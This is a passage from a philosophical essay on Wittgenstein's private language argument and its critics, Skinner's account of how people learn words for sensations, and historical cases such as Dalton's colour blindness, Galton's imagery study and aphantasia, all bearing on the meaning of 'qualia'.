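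The British philosopher A. J. Ayer replied in 1954, in a symposium with Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees, that the same reasoning would rule out public words as well. Suppose you check your memory of a train time against the timetable. You still have to recognise the figures on the page, and if you ask somebody else to read them out, you have to recognise the words you hear. Every check ends with something you recognise without further checking, and if that is never good enough, no check is ever complete.

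Wittgenstein's defenders have answered that you could always check a public object again. L. C. Holborow, replying to Mundle, said that a check need only be possible, whether or not anyone carries it out. But as the fruit cases showed, having fewer checks mostly makes mistakes harder to find. The diarist may also have some checks. If S has always come just before another sensation, the diarist has some reason to suspect a mistake when S seems to occur alone. A defender can say that the diarist must recognise the other sensation too, but Ayer could say that anyone checking a timetable must likewise recognise its figures.

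Ayer's reply seems to defeat this version of the argument. Even if it didn't, the argument would do little to undermine the word "qualia", because you can apply the general word today without remembering Monday's lemon. You only have to notice that there is something it is like to taste this one. Memory matters more to a claim such as "this tastes exactly as it did yesterday", the kind of claim that Dennett's story about two coffee tasters calls into question.

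### The argument from correctness

Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, thought that critics like Ayer were answering the wrong argument, because the diarist's question is "What do I mean by 'S'?" and not "Is this really S?" A sign has a meaning only if someone can use it wrongly while thinking that they are using it rightly. In the diary, nothing separates using "S" rightly from thinking that one is, so "S" has no meaning. Even a diarist with a perfect memory would face this problem. They would remember having a sensation on Monday, concentrating on it and writing down a letter, but this does not settle which later sensations the letter is for.

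Candlish and Wrisley agree with Kenny that the question is about meaning, but they think he slips back into doubts about memory. They read him as arguing that if the diarist could misremember the definition, the diarist doesn't know what "S" means. But people know many things that they could have got wrong. Candlish and Wrisley think the doubt is about whether the diarist defined anything on Monday in the first place.

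The obvious reply is that the sensation itself determines whether the diarist uses "S" correctly. Thursday's sensation either feels like Monday's or it doesn't, whatever the diarist believes, just as the next lump of yellow metal either is or isn't gold. A diarist who writes "S" for a different sensation has made a mistake, even if nobody ever discovers it.

This reply works only if "feels like Monday's" has a definite sense, and any two sensations are alike in some ways and unlike in others. If Monday's sensation was a mildly annoying itch on the left arm, a little like a tickle, a later one could match it in some of these respects and not others. Rhees argued that language supplies the sameness, because people need words to single out the respect that interests them. Mundle thought the reverse, that people notice a similarity first and then name it. He seems right about the order, since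 a dog can recognise a smell without words, but noticing a similarity does not settle which similarity a sign will be used for. Wittgenstein describes a man who struck himself on the breast during a discussion and said, "But surely another person can't have THIS pain!" Stressing "this" does not explain what would count as having the same pain.

The general word "qualia" does have a standard that other people apply. If a student used it for the acid that makes lemons sour, a teacher would correct her. This standard doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether thoughts have a felt quality of their own. Two philosophers who look inward and report opposite answers may each be going by what seems right to them.

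### Does the argument rely on verification?

In *Private Languages*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1964) attacked the version of the argument that Norman Malcolm had made famous in a review of Wittgenstein's book. As Coelho presents the dispute, the argument is that using a word for a kind of thing means following a rule, and a person must be able to break a rule without realising it. That is possible only if somebody else could find out that they had broken it. Nobody could find this out about a private sign, so no rule governs it and it isn't a word. Thomson objected to the step from "nobody could find out" to "there is nothing to find out".

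Thomson thought the requirement that somebody could find out was just the verification principle, which says that a statement has meaning only if there is some way to find out whether it is true. Most philosophers had given up this principle by then. She also thought it unclear what it is to follow a linguistic rule, and she doubted that Wittgenstein had meant to argue for any such thesis.

Clegg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Verification and Private Languages*, thinks commentators made Wittgenstein look like a verificationist. Ayer ended his criticism by insisting that descriptive statements need not be "directly verifiable by me". Clegg thinks Rhees's answer reinforced the impression that Wittgenstein believed such statements must be.

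Kenny answered Thomson in a footnote, agreeing that *Philosophical Investigations* does not contain the argument she states. Coelho complains that Kenny should have explained what was wrong with her statement of it, and offers his own explanation. Before you can ask whether anyone could find out if something is a K, you must have fixed what counts as a K. Wittgenstein denies that concentrating and making a sound can do that. Suppose you look at a crowded beach and say "glorp". No evidence could settle whether there is a glorp on the next beach, because you haven't fixed what counts as one.

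Coelho's answer works for the view that the diarist never defined anything. It doesn't help Malcolm or Holborow, whose versions require that a check be possible, and Thomson's charge looks fair against them. Some of Wittgenstein's own phrases seem to support the charge, such as "justification consists in appealing to something independent". But he also says that if experience is private, it is possible "though unverifiable" that one section of mankind has one sensation of red and another section a different one. A strict verificationist would have called that possibility meaningless. This is weak evidence against the charge, because Wittgenstein may just be drawing out what follows from a view he rejects.

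If an argument against private language needs the verification principle, it gives people who reject that principle no reason to doubt that lemons either taste the same to two people or taste different.

### The argument from the missing background

Wittgenstein imagines that human beings showed no outward signs of pain, so that nobody could teach a child the word "toothache". He then supposes that the child is a genius and invents a name for the sensation, and he asks what it means to say that the child has named his pain. People forget, he says, that naming needs "a great deal of stage-setting in the language". When someone names a pain, the grammar of the word "pain" already shows where the new word belongs. The person who learned "sepia" from a brown patch knew other colour words, but the child has no words for sensations.

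A diarist with a private language has no right to say that "S" stands for a sensation, because "sensation" is a word of the common language. It does not help to say only that the diarist "has something", because those words are common too. Wittgenstein says that a person doing philosophy ends up wanting "just to emit an inarticulate sound".

Wittgenstein's argument extends his remarks on pointing to nuts and vases. Pointing can name something only if the surrounding language settles what sort of thing the name is for. A speaker of a private language cannot get this from a public language or from their own inner life, so they cannot name anything just by pointing inward.

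The premise about the speaker's inner life is the easiest to attack. Minds may have built-in ways of sorting experiences. A newborn that screws up its face at sour things and sucks at sweet ones already treats some tastes as alike. Fodor thought that people have an inner language of thought before they learn a public one, and Papineau and Chalmers have defended concepts that a person gains by attending to an experience. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that sorting tastes is different from naming them, because a baby that one day sucks at something sour has not misused a word.

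Another reply is that real people already have a public language. Holborow described a "partially private language", in which the speaker uses ordinary words for the general character of a sensation and then picks out a specific type that has no word and no outward sign. You might have two kinds of headache and call them A and B because they feel different in a way you can't explain. Holborow thought you could really tell them apart if the difference was striking enough. Coelho objects that if nobody could check the identification even in principle, it still makes no sense to call it correct or mistaken. He would accept the names if you could describe the difference by comparison with other inner experiences, even though no existing word fits it.

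Coelho's objection seems too strong. If you sort your headaches into A and B for a year, and then find that aspirin relieves only A, you would conclude that you had been telling two things apart all along. The discovery would give the names a public use, as the manometer did for "S", but it is hard to believe that you were not telling the headaches apart before you bought the aspirin.

This argument applies with much less force to "qualia" than to "S", because people who meet the word already know "taste", "look", "feel" and "experience", and teachers explain it in those terms. The problem returns if a philosopher takes that background away by saying that a quale is not a reaction, a judgement, a resemblance to something else or anything that words could convey, but just *this*. Each denial removes something that helped the hearer know what to attend to. Dennett's strict sense of "qualia"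 removes much of the background, while the broad sense keeps most of it.

### Kripke's argument from rules

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that Wittgenstein's remarks on private language only draw a consequence from what he had already said about following rules. Kripke offered this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and admitted that Wittgenstein might not have approved of this formulation.

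Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, a function that gives different answers for some sums you have never done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, and is not questioning your arithmetic or your memory.

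Your past answers cannot settle which function you meant, since they fit both. Your dispositions to answer cannot settle it either, because some numbers are too long for you to add and you are also disposed to make mistakes. Dispositions also describe what you *will* say, whereas a meaning settles what you *ought* to say. If you reply that meaning plus is a basic mental state that needs no further explanation, the sceptic asks how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answers to infinitely many sums. He concludes that there is no fact about what anybody means by any word.

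Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact makes "Jones means plus" true, but denies that words are therefore meaningless. He asks instead when people are justified in saying it. They are justified when Jones's answers to addition problems agree with their own in enough cases. Since this depends on other people, it cannot apply to a person considered alone. If a Robinson Crusoe isolated since birth confidently called a blue thing "green", he would not be departing from anybody's use of the word. On this view, there cannot be a private language.

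Kripke's book still dominates the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022, substantially revised November 2026) uses it to organise the whole discussion. But many philosophers have rejected the argument. Simon Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its answers would fit quus as well as plus, and adding more speakers would not solve a lone speaker's problem. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think that a practice needs regular repetition but not more than one person. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, doubts that the proposed solution is coherent. If no fact settles what a sentence means, it is hard to see how a fact could settle whether any sentence is true, including the sceptic's own.

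There are also doubts about whether the argument is Wittgenstein's. Candlish and Wrisley note that he dismisses the paradox about rules as a misunderstanding immediately after stating it. And if the point about rules already showed that a private language is impossible, the diary example would be unnecessary.

Whether Crusoe could have a language is a separate dispute, because his language would not be private in Wittgenstein's sense. He could use its words for palm trees and goats, and a visitor could learn them. Norman Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, describes two camps. One holds that following a rule is a social practice, so it makes no sense to suppose that someone who grew up in complete isolation could follow one. The other holds that following a rule requires only a regular way of acting, which a solitary person could have. Candlish and Wrisley suggest that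 both camps may be partly right, by analogy with chess, which is essentially a game for two, though you can play it against yourself.

Kripke's argument gives no special reason to worry about "qualia", since his sceptic attacks "plus" and "table" just as much. On his solution, "qualia" has meaning as other words do, because people accept some uses of it and reject others. Oddly, though, the solution also implies that Norma and Abby, the supposed spectrum inverts, are each justified in saying that the other means the same by "how red looks", since they agree in everything they say about it. Anyone who thinks the phrase refers to a different quality for each of them must think that reference depends on something besides agreement in use.

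### What follows about "qualia"

The conclusion that nobody can give a word a meaning just by pointing inward has much better support than the stronger conclusion that a word like "S" has no meaning at all. The weaker conclusion does not depend on the verification principle or on doubts about memory, and it fits what happens when people point to nuts and vases.

Nobody learns "qualia" by silently concentrating, as Wittgenstein's diarist tries to do with "S". Readers learn it from books, which explain it in familiar words and give examples such as coffee and stubbed toes. To show that it has no meaning, a critic would have to add that all its meaning comes from pointing inward. Some believers in qualia come close to saying this when they hold that the examples only direct a person's attention, and that the experience itself then fixes what the word means. The weaker conclusion, that inward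 pointing alone cannot give a word meaning, is a serious objection to them if they also think attention could do this without the examples and familiar words. It is no objection to people who think the word gets most of its meaning from the examples, contrasts and corrections.

The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* reports that many philosophers have used the impossibility of a private language to argue against mind-body dualism, and some have gone on to defend versions of behaviorism. The weaker conclusion that pointing inward cannot name an experience would not establish behaviorism, because the experience may still exist and people may be able to name it in some other way.

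### Block's reply

Ned Block argues that Wittgenstein conceded too much to believers in qualia. In notes for his lectures, Wittgenstein describes someone who says one day that he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red, and who then remarks how cold the glowing coals look and how warm the clear sky. Wittgenstein thought that people might then be inclined to say that this person saw as red what they saw as blue. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007), Block calls this kind of inverted spectrum innocuous.

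He calls another kind dangerous, and Norma and Abby would be an example. Both can truly say that Coke cans look red to them, so the words "looks red" leave out the difference between their experiences. In Block's usage, qualia are contents of experience that natural language cannot fully capture, so this would be a difference in qualia.

Block argues that someone who accepts the innocuous kind of colour inversion has no good way of resisting the dangerous kind. If the way colours look to a person could switch one morning, it seems that another person could have been born with them switched and learned to call tomatoes red like everyone else. Block adds that his argument does not require the two people to be indistinguishable in behaviour, so he can set aside objections that apply only to swaps nobody could detect.

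David Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, thinks Wittgenstein did not regard the inverted spectrum as a hypothesis. Stern thinks even the claim that Wittgenstein assumes it in order to refute it concedes too much, because it implies that people understand what they are assuming. Stern also reports John Canfield's objection that Block assumes the claims about qualia that he sets out to defend. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, makes a similar charge. Block says that, like Wittgenstein, he rejects the "inner arena" model of the mind, but Ma thinks Block's argument depends on it.

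For a follower of Wittgenstein, the idea that the man with the cold-looking coals sees red as blue makes sense only because of what he says about coals and sky, so the same idea makes no sense when applied to people who say nothing unusual. Block treats such remarks as evidence of a difference in experience that could exist without them. This dispute is close to the one over whether the diarist's sensation can serve as its own standard, so Block's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks it cannot.

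Even so, Block explains what he means by "qualia" entirely in public words. If he is right, people could share the meaning of the word even though no public phrase would fully describe what any particular quale is like.

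## How people learn words for sensations, and which differences go unnoticed

Small children learn to say "it hurts" from adults who cannot feel the pain. Adults teaching the word "dog" can see whether there is a dog, but to teach "hurt" they have to rely on other evidence, such as a grazed knee or a howl. What the child ends up meaning by "hurt" may depend on which evidence the adults use.

In *The operational analysis of psychological terms* (1945), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner asked how a community teaches words for sensations. As a behaviourist, he explained behaviour, including speech, largely by its past consequences. On his account, a child learns "red" because adults respond well when she says it in front of red things but not green ones. He called this good response reinforcement. It works only if the adults can see the red thing too, so they can't teach "toothache" in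 the same way, because they can't see the child's toothache.

Skinner called a toothache a private stimulus, meaning an event inside the body that only the speaker can react to. He did not think it was made of special stuff. In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, available online from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020), he allows that better instruments might one day make such events public in a laboratory. They would still be private in ordinary conversation, where children learn to talk. He was explaining how the word "toothache" comes to depend on what is going on in the speaker's tooth. Someone who believes in qualia will also want to know whether a toothache feels the same to everyone who uses the word.

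### Skinner's four routes

Adults can teach a word from the public circumstances that usually go with a sensation. When a child cuts herself or is hit hard, adults teach her to say "That hurts". Skinner compares this with a blind man learning the names of objects on a tray by touch, while a teacher who can see them tells him whether he has the names right. This can work very well, because things that look alike to the teacher nearly always feel alike to the man.

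The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because a blind man who learns the word "cup" learns a name for cups, not for how they feel to his fingertips. If "hurt" worked the same way, it would be a word for injuries. But nobody corrects a child whose mouth is numb from an injection when she truthfully says that the dentist's drilling doesn't hurt.

People can also learn a word for a sensation from the behaviour that accompanies it. Skinner thought this was the more common route, and his example is "toothache". A dentist might sometimes be able to identify a toothache from the tooth, but parents go by the child's grimaces, groans and hand held to the jaw. This behaviour tracks the pain more closely than the hole in the tooth does, because it stops when the injection works and the hole remains. The word is tied to whatever makes people hold their jaws and groan, which leaves open how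 the sensation feels.

Parents can also guess wrong, and children can pretend. Skinner points out that nobody can successfully challenge a person who pleads a headache to get out of an unpleasant task. He says that people describe complicated states using words they already have for simpler ones, and that most words for private states, "from heartburn to *Weltschmerz*", originate this way. He admits that this doesn't explain how people learned the simpler words.

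Other words first describe public things and are then applied to feelings that resemble them. People call a mood "agitated", "depressed" or "ebullient" after learning these words from things such as churning or boiling water. Adults don't need access to the mood to teach the word, but without that access they can't check which likeness the speaker has in mind, so two people might use "ebullient" for moods that resemble boiling water in different ways.

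Skinner noticed that some of these words may not rest on a likeness at all. People call a needle sharp because it has a fine point, and they also call the pain of being pricked by it sharp. A patient with a sharp pain in the side need not have anything there that is pointed or resembles a point. The pain only has to be somewhat like the pain that needles cause. Skinner (1989), in *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, went further and used the history of words to argue that the word for a feeling almost always comes from the word for its cause. If he is right, many words that seem to describe how a sensation feels actually refer to what typically causes it. The AskPhilosophers philosopher made the same suggestion about "salty".

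The last route applies to words for things the speaker does. A child learns to count aloud, and adults call it counting. She then counts in a whisper, and later without moving her lips, and still calls it counting although nobody else can now observe it. Skinner expected words learned this way to be more reliable, provided that the silent version differs from the spoken one only in strength, which the adults can't check. This route also doesn't explain how people learn words for toothache or the taste of lemons, because those sensations don't start as actions that others can observe.

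People probably learn most words for sensations in several ways at once. Skinner's example is "I am hungry". Adults may accept this from a child because she missed lunch, because she is eyeing the bread, or because she says she could eat a horse, and the child also feels hunger pangs. So the sentence can mean that she has not eaten for a long time, that the smell of food makes her mouth water, or that she has hunger pangs. These meanings differ, but the difference rarely matters because she should eat in every case.

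According to Skinner, terms for private events have "never formed a stable and acceptable vocabulary of reasonably uniform usage" because all four routes are loose. He thought this looseness also affects what people know about themselves. People who suddenly have to tell fine shades of colour apart usually say they now "see" colours they had not seen before. A person may never distinguish between two private states if the community doesn't make them do so.

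### A word in place of a cry

In section 244 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein suggests one way a person could learn the word "pain". A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and, later, sentences as new pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein denies that this makes "pain" mean crying, because someone who says "it hurts" says it instead of crying and is not reporting that they cry.

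Both accounts begin with what adults can see and hear. On Skinner's, the child learns to react to something inside her with the right word, which sounds like labelling. On Wittgenstein's, the child already cries when he is in pain and learns to say something instead. He doesn't have to look inward and identify the pain before saying "ow", just as he didn't have to before crying. So the question of whether he has identified it correctly doesn't come up, and neither does the diarist's problem of having no criterion of correctness.

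Wittgenstein suggests, as one possibility, that words for pain replace a child's natural cries. This fits "ow" very well and "it hurts" fairly well, but it fits other uses less well. "Tell me if this hurts" doesn't replace a cry, and neither does "My tooth hurt yesterday", because nobody cries today over a pain that has gone. Once a child has the sentences, though, he can presumably learn to use them in the past tense. Many experiences also have no cry to replace. A lemon makes a baby screw up its face, but there is no natural expression for how turquoise looks.

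Henry Hardy, whose Oxford thesis *Subjective Experience* defends the everyday view that people talk to one another about their feelings, has another objection. He agrees that expressing a pain is different from naming one, but thinks a person can do both at once. If so, "pain" could still be the name of a feeling even though saying "I'm in pain" serves the same purpose as a cry.

Wittgenstein's suggestion leaves the feeling as open as Skinner's routes do. It ties the word to whatever makes people cry out.

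### Assuming that others feel the same

Most people would say they know well enough what another person's toothache is like, because they have had one. Hardy's earlier thesis, *Subjective Experiences* (1974), describes the assumption behind this. A parent who sees a child fall over and cry infers that the child feels what the parent would feel. Hardy calls the blow and the cry "teaching links", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher David Pears. The inference assumes that similar sensations go with similar causes and similar behaviour. If that were false, he says, sensation words would be useless for one of their most important purposes, telling people what we feel.

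Wittgenstein asked how anyone could generalise so irresponsibly from their own case alone. Hardy answers that "it cannot be irresponsible to do one's best", since analogy is the only evidence available. This seems fair as a defence of parents, but it isn't much of an argument that the conclusion is true, because the best available evidence can still be poor.

Hardy's better arguments are against the view that public surroundings alone define sensation words, however the sensation feels to different people. On that view, somebody who had never felt pain could know exactly what "pain" meant and then fail to recognise pain on first feeling it. Hardy can accept this for "headache", which a person might understand as a pain in the head, but not for "pain". The word "sensation" is harder still to explain from outside, because there is no wider public category to put sensations in. He concludes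 that people have to learn from their own experience what sort of thing a sensation is. If he is right, they also have to learn from their own experience what "qualia" means.

Hardy himself thinks a word like "pain" applies only when both the feel and the surroundings are right. If one occurred without the other, people would have to drop the word or redefine it. He admits that the teaching links give no information about the feel, and that believing people have similar feelings is partly a matter of faith. He also predicts that if people learned that their feelings were not similar, there would be "great distress", and they would communicate much less, if at all.

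People have in fact discovered, more than once, that the assumption was false for some of them.

### Dalton's geranium

The English chemist John Dalton gave a talk in Manchester about his own eyesight on 31 October 1794, when he was 28. The paper, published in 1798, was the first systematic study of colour blindness, according to Franklin in *John Dalton’s eyes*. The condition can hardly have been new, but little had been published about it. Dalton cited a 1777 letter about a shoemaker named Thomas Harris who could not distinguish colours.

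Dalton had studied the theory of light and colour without noticing anything odd about his own vision, and Zientzia.eus' *The Dalton Daltonism* reports that he blamed his difficulties on confusing names. He told his audience he had always thought that "several colours were injudiciously named". When he took up botany he had to pay more attention to colour, and people thought he was joking when he asked in earnest whether a flower was blue or pink.

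In the autumn of 1792 Dalton happened to look at a geranium by candlelight. The flower was pink. By day it had looked almost exactly sky-blue to him, but by candlelight it had no blue in it and was what he called red, a striking contrast to him. Other people, except his brother, saw no such change. Dalton then looked at the spectrum from a prism. He found that most people distinguished six colours in it, while he saw two or at most three.

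A colour-blind person can talk about colours for more than twenty years before finding out, because he can call grass green, blood red and the sky blue without being able to tell every green from every red. Differences in brightness and texture also help him name colours correctly, and other people often mention what colour things are. *On Colour-Blindness* was written by a man born in 1814 who was very fond of bright colours. He was about eight or ten when he mistook a piece of red cloth for a green leaf. A Victorian magazine described a tailor who excelled as a cutter and learned that he was colour-blind only after he was promoted to foreman.

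Dalton suspected that the fluid inside his eyes was tinted blue, and asked for them to be examined after his death. In 1844 his doctor found that the fluid was clear. By then the English physician Thomas Young had proposed that Dalton lacked working fibres for one of three principal colours. In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell and his wife Katherine tested visitors to their London home with a box of mirrors and lenses. Visitors used it to mix coloured lights until the mixture matched a given colour. The Maxwells concluded that most colour-blind people confuse red and green. With the box, they could find out which lights a person could not tell apart, whatever names the person used for them.

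When Dalton said a geranium was sky-blue, he was reporting that it looked to him like the sky. It was still unclear after 1794 whether the sky looked to him as it does to other people, so nobody learned from any of this how the geranium looked to him.

### Galton's breakfast table

In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton, in *Statistics of Mental Imagery*, described a questionnaire on how vividly people picture things. He asked them to picture their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning, and to say whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether all the objects were well defined at once, and whether the colours of the china, toast and mustard were distinct and natural.

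Galton began with scientific friends, and most of them protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery. One wrote that Galton's questions mistakenly assumed there was a "mind's eye" that saw "images". He said it was "only by a figure of speech" that he could describe his memory of a scene as a picture he saw, and that he no more saw it than a man who knows a thousand lines of Sophocles sees the lines. But in general society, many people told Galton that they habitually saw such pictures in full colour, and they were surprised that he seemed to doubt it. He compared the scientists to a colour-blind man who has not discovered his defect and naturally supposes that everyone else is making things up.

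Educated people commonly said "I can see it in my mind's eye," some meaning it literally and others as a metaphor, and neither group had noticed the other.

Galton then ranked the answers of 100 men, 19 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, from the most vivid imagery to the least. The top answer was "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The man ranked 50th, a physiologist, put the brightness of his image at one-half to two-thirds of the original. The man ranked last wrote that his powers were zero and added, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." Galton compared these answers with those of 172 boys at Charterhouse school, whose science master had explained the questions to them.

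Galton was proud that his method needed no external measure. He pointed out that you can put eleven men in order of height without a ruler by comparing them with one another. But you can compare heights directly by standing the men side by side, and Galton had only descriptions of mental images. He could rank them only by assuming that "fairly clear" meant the same thing from one man as from the next. The extremes of his list are the safest part, because "do not see it" and "as bright as the actual scene" are hard to read as descriptions of the same thing. The middle could easily be in the wrong order.

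Galton concluded that scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visualising, but this has not held up. *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* repeated his study with modern scientists and undergraduates, and found no scientist who lacked imagery altogether and very few whose imagery was feeble. It also found that Galton's own published figures don't support his claim, and it suggests that the striking replies he received at the start misled him. People still repeat the claim. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*, a paper on college students who cannot form mental images, quotes Galton's line without mentioning the correction. His mistake about scientists as a group doesn't affect the case of the letter-writer, who really had thought that the mind's eye was a figure of speech.

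### People who learn late that others see pictures

In 2010 the magazine *Discover* ran an article about a patient, M.X., who had lost his mental imagery. More than twenty readers contacted the researchers who had studied him to say that they also lacked imagery, but had done so all their lives. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015), in *Lives without imagery*, sent them a questionnaire and named the condition aphantasia.

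Zeman (2019), in *The Eye's Mind*, summarised the results for 21 people, 19 of them men. They had typically learned in early adulthood, from a conversation, an article or a class, that other people were speaking literally when they talked of seeing things in the mind. About half lacked imagery in every sense, so they could not call up a tune or a smell either. Two-thirds had poor memory for events in their own lives. Most people work out how many windows their homes have by picturing the rooms, but this group could answer without a picture. The discovery had only a modest emotional effect on them, in contrast to Hardy's "great distress".

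Seventeen of the 21 had visual dreams, so most of them knew what it was to see something that wasn't there and could have understood "seeing in the mind's eye" literally. They hadn't, because they didn't see things this way when asked to picture them, and they assumed that other people were like them.

*Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports that more than 14,000 people wrote to the researchers after the 2015 paper, most of them describing lifelong aphantasia. It estimates that 0.7% of people have "extreme aphantasia", meaning the lowest possible score on a standard vividness questionnaire. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* gives a figure of about 4%. The estimates presumably differ because they depend on how faint an image has to be before it counts as none.

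People with aphantasia also differ from others in ways that don't depend on how they describe themselves. This is the best reason to doubt that everybody has the same faint experience when they think of a breakfast table and that some people are just readier to call it seeing. In one test, people imagine one of two patterns, then look into a device that shows one of the patterns to each eye. Viewers usually see only one pattern at a time, and most people are more likely to see the one they imagined. This effect is largely missing in people with aphantasia. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* takes such results to show that people with aphantasia really lack the images and are not just misdescribing them.

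People with aphantasia also respond less than others to frightening stories, but no less to frightening pictures, as *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports. As eyewitnesses, they recall less but are just as accurate, according to *Real-world implications of aphantasia*. Yet they report no difficulty understanding what they hear or read, which is why nobody had noticed aphantasia. Readers who picture a house in a novel and readers who don't can both follow the plot.

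### Why the differences stayed hidden

In all these cases people used the words successfully for years before anybody found a difference. The differences came out because they affected something public, such as whether a man could tell two flowers apart. They also needed an occasion, which for Dalton was botany and for the tailor was a job in which he had to deal with the colour of the cloth as well as its shape. Both cases fit Skinner's remark that people may never draw a distinction unless something forces them to.

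These differences went unnoticed for so long partly because people interpreted one another charitably. When Dalton said something odd about a flower, his friends naturally assumed he was joking. Dalton blamed the names of the colours, and Galton's correspondent decided that other people were speaking figuratively. Each of them wrongly assumed that everyone's experience was the same.

This is awkward for Hardy, because the argument from analogy he uses is what misled these people. The man who could not picture his breakfast table reasoned from his own case that nobody else could picture theirs, and the people who could picture theirs wrongly assumed that everyone could. They had all sat down to breakfast, but these shared circumstances did not give them the same experiences.

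Dalton's brother saw the geranium change colour as he did, which suggests that people with similar eyes and brains have similar experiences in similar circumstances. This narrower assumption may well be true for most people and most sensations, and it is a better guide than circumstances alone. If about 4% of people have aphantasia, someone who can picture a breakfast table and assumes that a stranger can too will be right about 24 times out of 25. But nobody knows in advance which similarities between bodies matter, and people have found out only when a difference in experience had effects that others could observe.

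*The Qualities of Qualia* (de León, 1997) argues that because people learn language from public things, what they say will match even if their qualia don't. Dalton's case shows that this isn't true of every difference. If one person can tell two colours apart and another can't, they will eventually say different things if someone shows them those colours. The argument could hold only for differences that preserve every distinction, such as a perfectly systematic swap of colours, and the history of colour blindness is no evidence either way about those.

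### Hurlburt's beeper

Dalton and Galton's friends discovered their differences by accident, but the American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades looking for such differences with a method he calls Descriptive Experience Sampling. A volunteer carries a beeper that sounds through an earpiece at random moments of an ordinary day, and notes what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within a day or so, an interviewer discusses about half a dozen of these moments with them in detail. They repeat this over several days, and Hurlburt gives little weight to the first interviews, which he regards as practice.

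People need the practice because they arrive with general beliefs about their own minds and loose ways of describing them. A volunteer may say "I was thinking that I should ring my sister". The interviewer asks whether there were words, whether the volunteer heard or said them, and exactly what they were. Quite often there were no words, and some people who are sure that they think in words find few or none in their samples. In a 2008 study by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, thirty students each described ten moments, and they were talking to themselves in only about a quarter of those moments. Skinner's last route helps to explain how people could be so mistaken. A child who learned "counting" and "saying" by doing them aloud can go on using the words for anything silent that has the same result.

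Unlike the trader who refuses to call a plum a mangosteen, the interviewer can't see what the volunteer experienced. But if a volunteer claims to have seen a picture and has no idea whether it was in colour, the interviewer can ask whether "saw" was the right word. Over several days the volunteer learns to use "saw", "heard" and "felt" more carefully.

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that careful reports are accurate. He and Hurlburt interviewed a volunteer, whom they called Melanie, about samples of her experience, and published the transcripts with their disagreements in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). Schwitzgebel thinks people can be badly wrong even about experiences they are having at the time. He also worries that the reports are partly influenced by what the volunteers expect and what the interviewer seems to want.

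One of Schwitzgebel's examples is dreams. In the 1940s, most American students who answered a questionnaire said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he put the same question to students some sixty years later, far fewer said so. He doubts that dreams gained colour when films did, and suspects that people had been describing their dreams by comparison with films. Hurlburt could fairly reply that these students were generalising about years of dreams, which his method is designed to prevent. But volunteers who spend a week with the same interviewer might still come to use "saw" and "heard" alike because they have picked up the interviewer's habits. A wine course carries the same risk, but there the teacher can pour two unlabelled glasses and check whether the students can tell them apart.

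## Defining experience by lists of examples

Schwitzgebel thinks people are often wrong about their own experiences, but can easily learn what "experience" means. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), he defined "phenomenal consciousness" by listing some things that are conscious experiences and some that are not, and asking readers to notice the difference. A quale in the broad sense is what a particular conscious experience is like, so a definition that works for one term should work for the other. It explains the general word, which is like "fruit" in the analogy, but doesn't tell anyone which quality "the taste of lemon" refers to.

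Schwitzgebel was replying to the philosopher Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism, the view that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. Frankish had argued that if believers in phenomenal consciousness define it as having remarkable features, such as being nonphysical or infallibly known, it probably doesn't exist. If they define it without those features, they are left with something nobody denies, such as a tendency to make certain judgements about oneself. Schwitzgebel wanted a definition that avoided both results.

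### Why the usual kinds of definition fail

A textbook can define a rectangle as a flat four-sided figure with right angles because the concept has parts. Schwitzgebel thinks the concept of phenomenal consciousness has no such parts. Even if it turned out to have some, he says, choosing an analysis now would beg the question against researchers who reject that analysis.

A textbook can also define a heart by its function, as the organ that pumps blood. Defining consciousness this way would require people to agree on what it does, and some doubt that it does anything.

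Synonyms such as "qualia", "what-it's-like-ness" and "stream of experience" don't help either, because Frankish can ask of each whether it means something remarkable or something trivial. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) reports the philosopher Pete Mandik's complaint that attempts to define "phenomenal" go round in a circle of synonyms.

Other philosophers had already resorted to examples. Schwitzgebel reads John Searle, Ned Block and David Chalmers as mixing examples with synonyms. He thinks they did reasonably well, but that they gave too few examples of what consciousness is not and were either vague about their positive examples or included contentious ones.

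### The two lists

Schwitzgebel's positive examples begin with sensations. He asks readers to notice what they are seeing, listen for the hum of a computer fan, stroke their chins and sip a drink. If they press the heels of their palms against their closed eyes for several seconds, they will probably see a swarm of bright colours and shapes, called phosphenes. Then he asks them to picture the Eiffel Tower, imagine somebody singing "Happy Birthday", and imagine how it would feel to stretch their arms back and wiggle their fingers.

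He also lists vivid emotions, such as sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and conscious thoughts and desires, such as thinking "what a jerk!" or craving a dessert. He includes dreams too, although a dreamer is in one sense unconscious.

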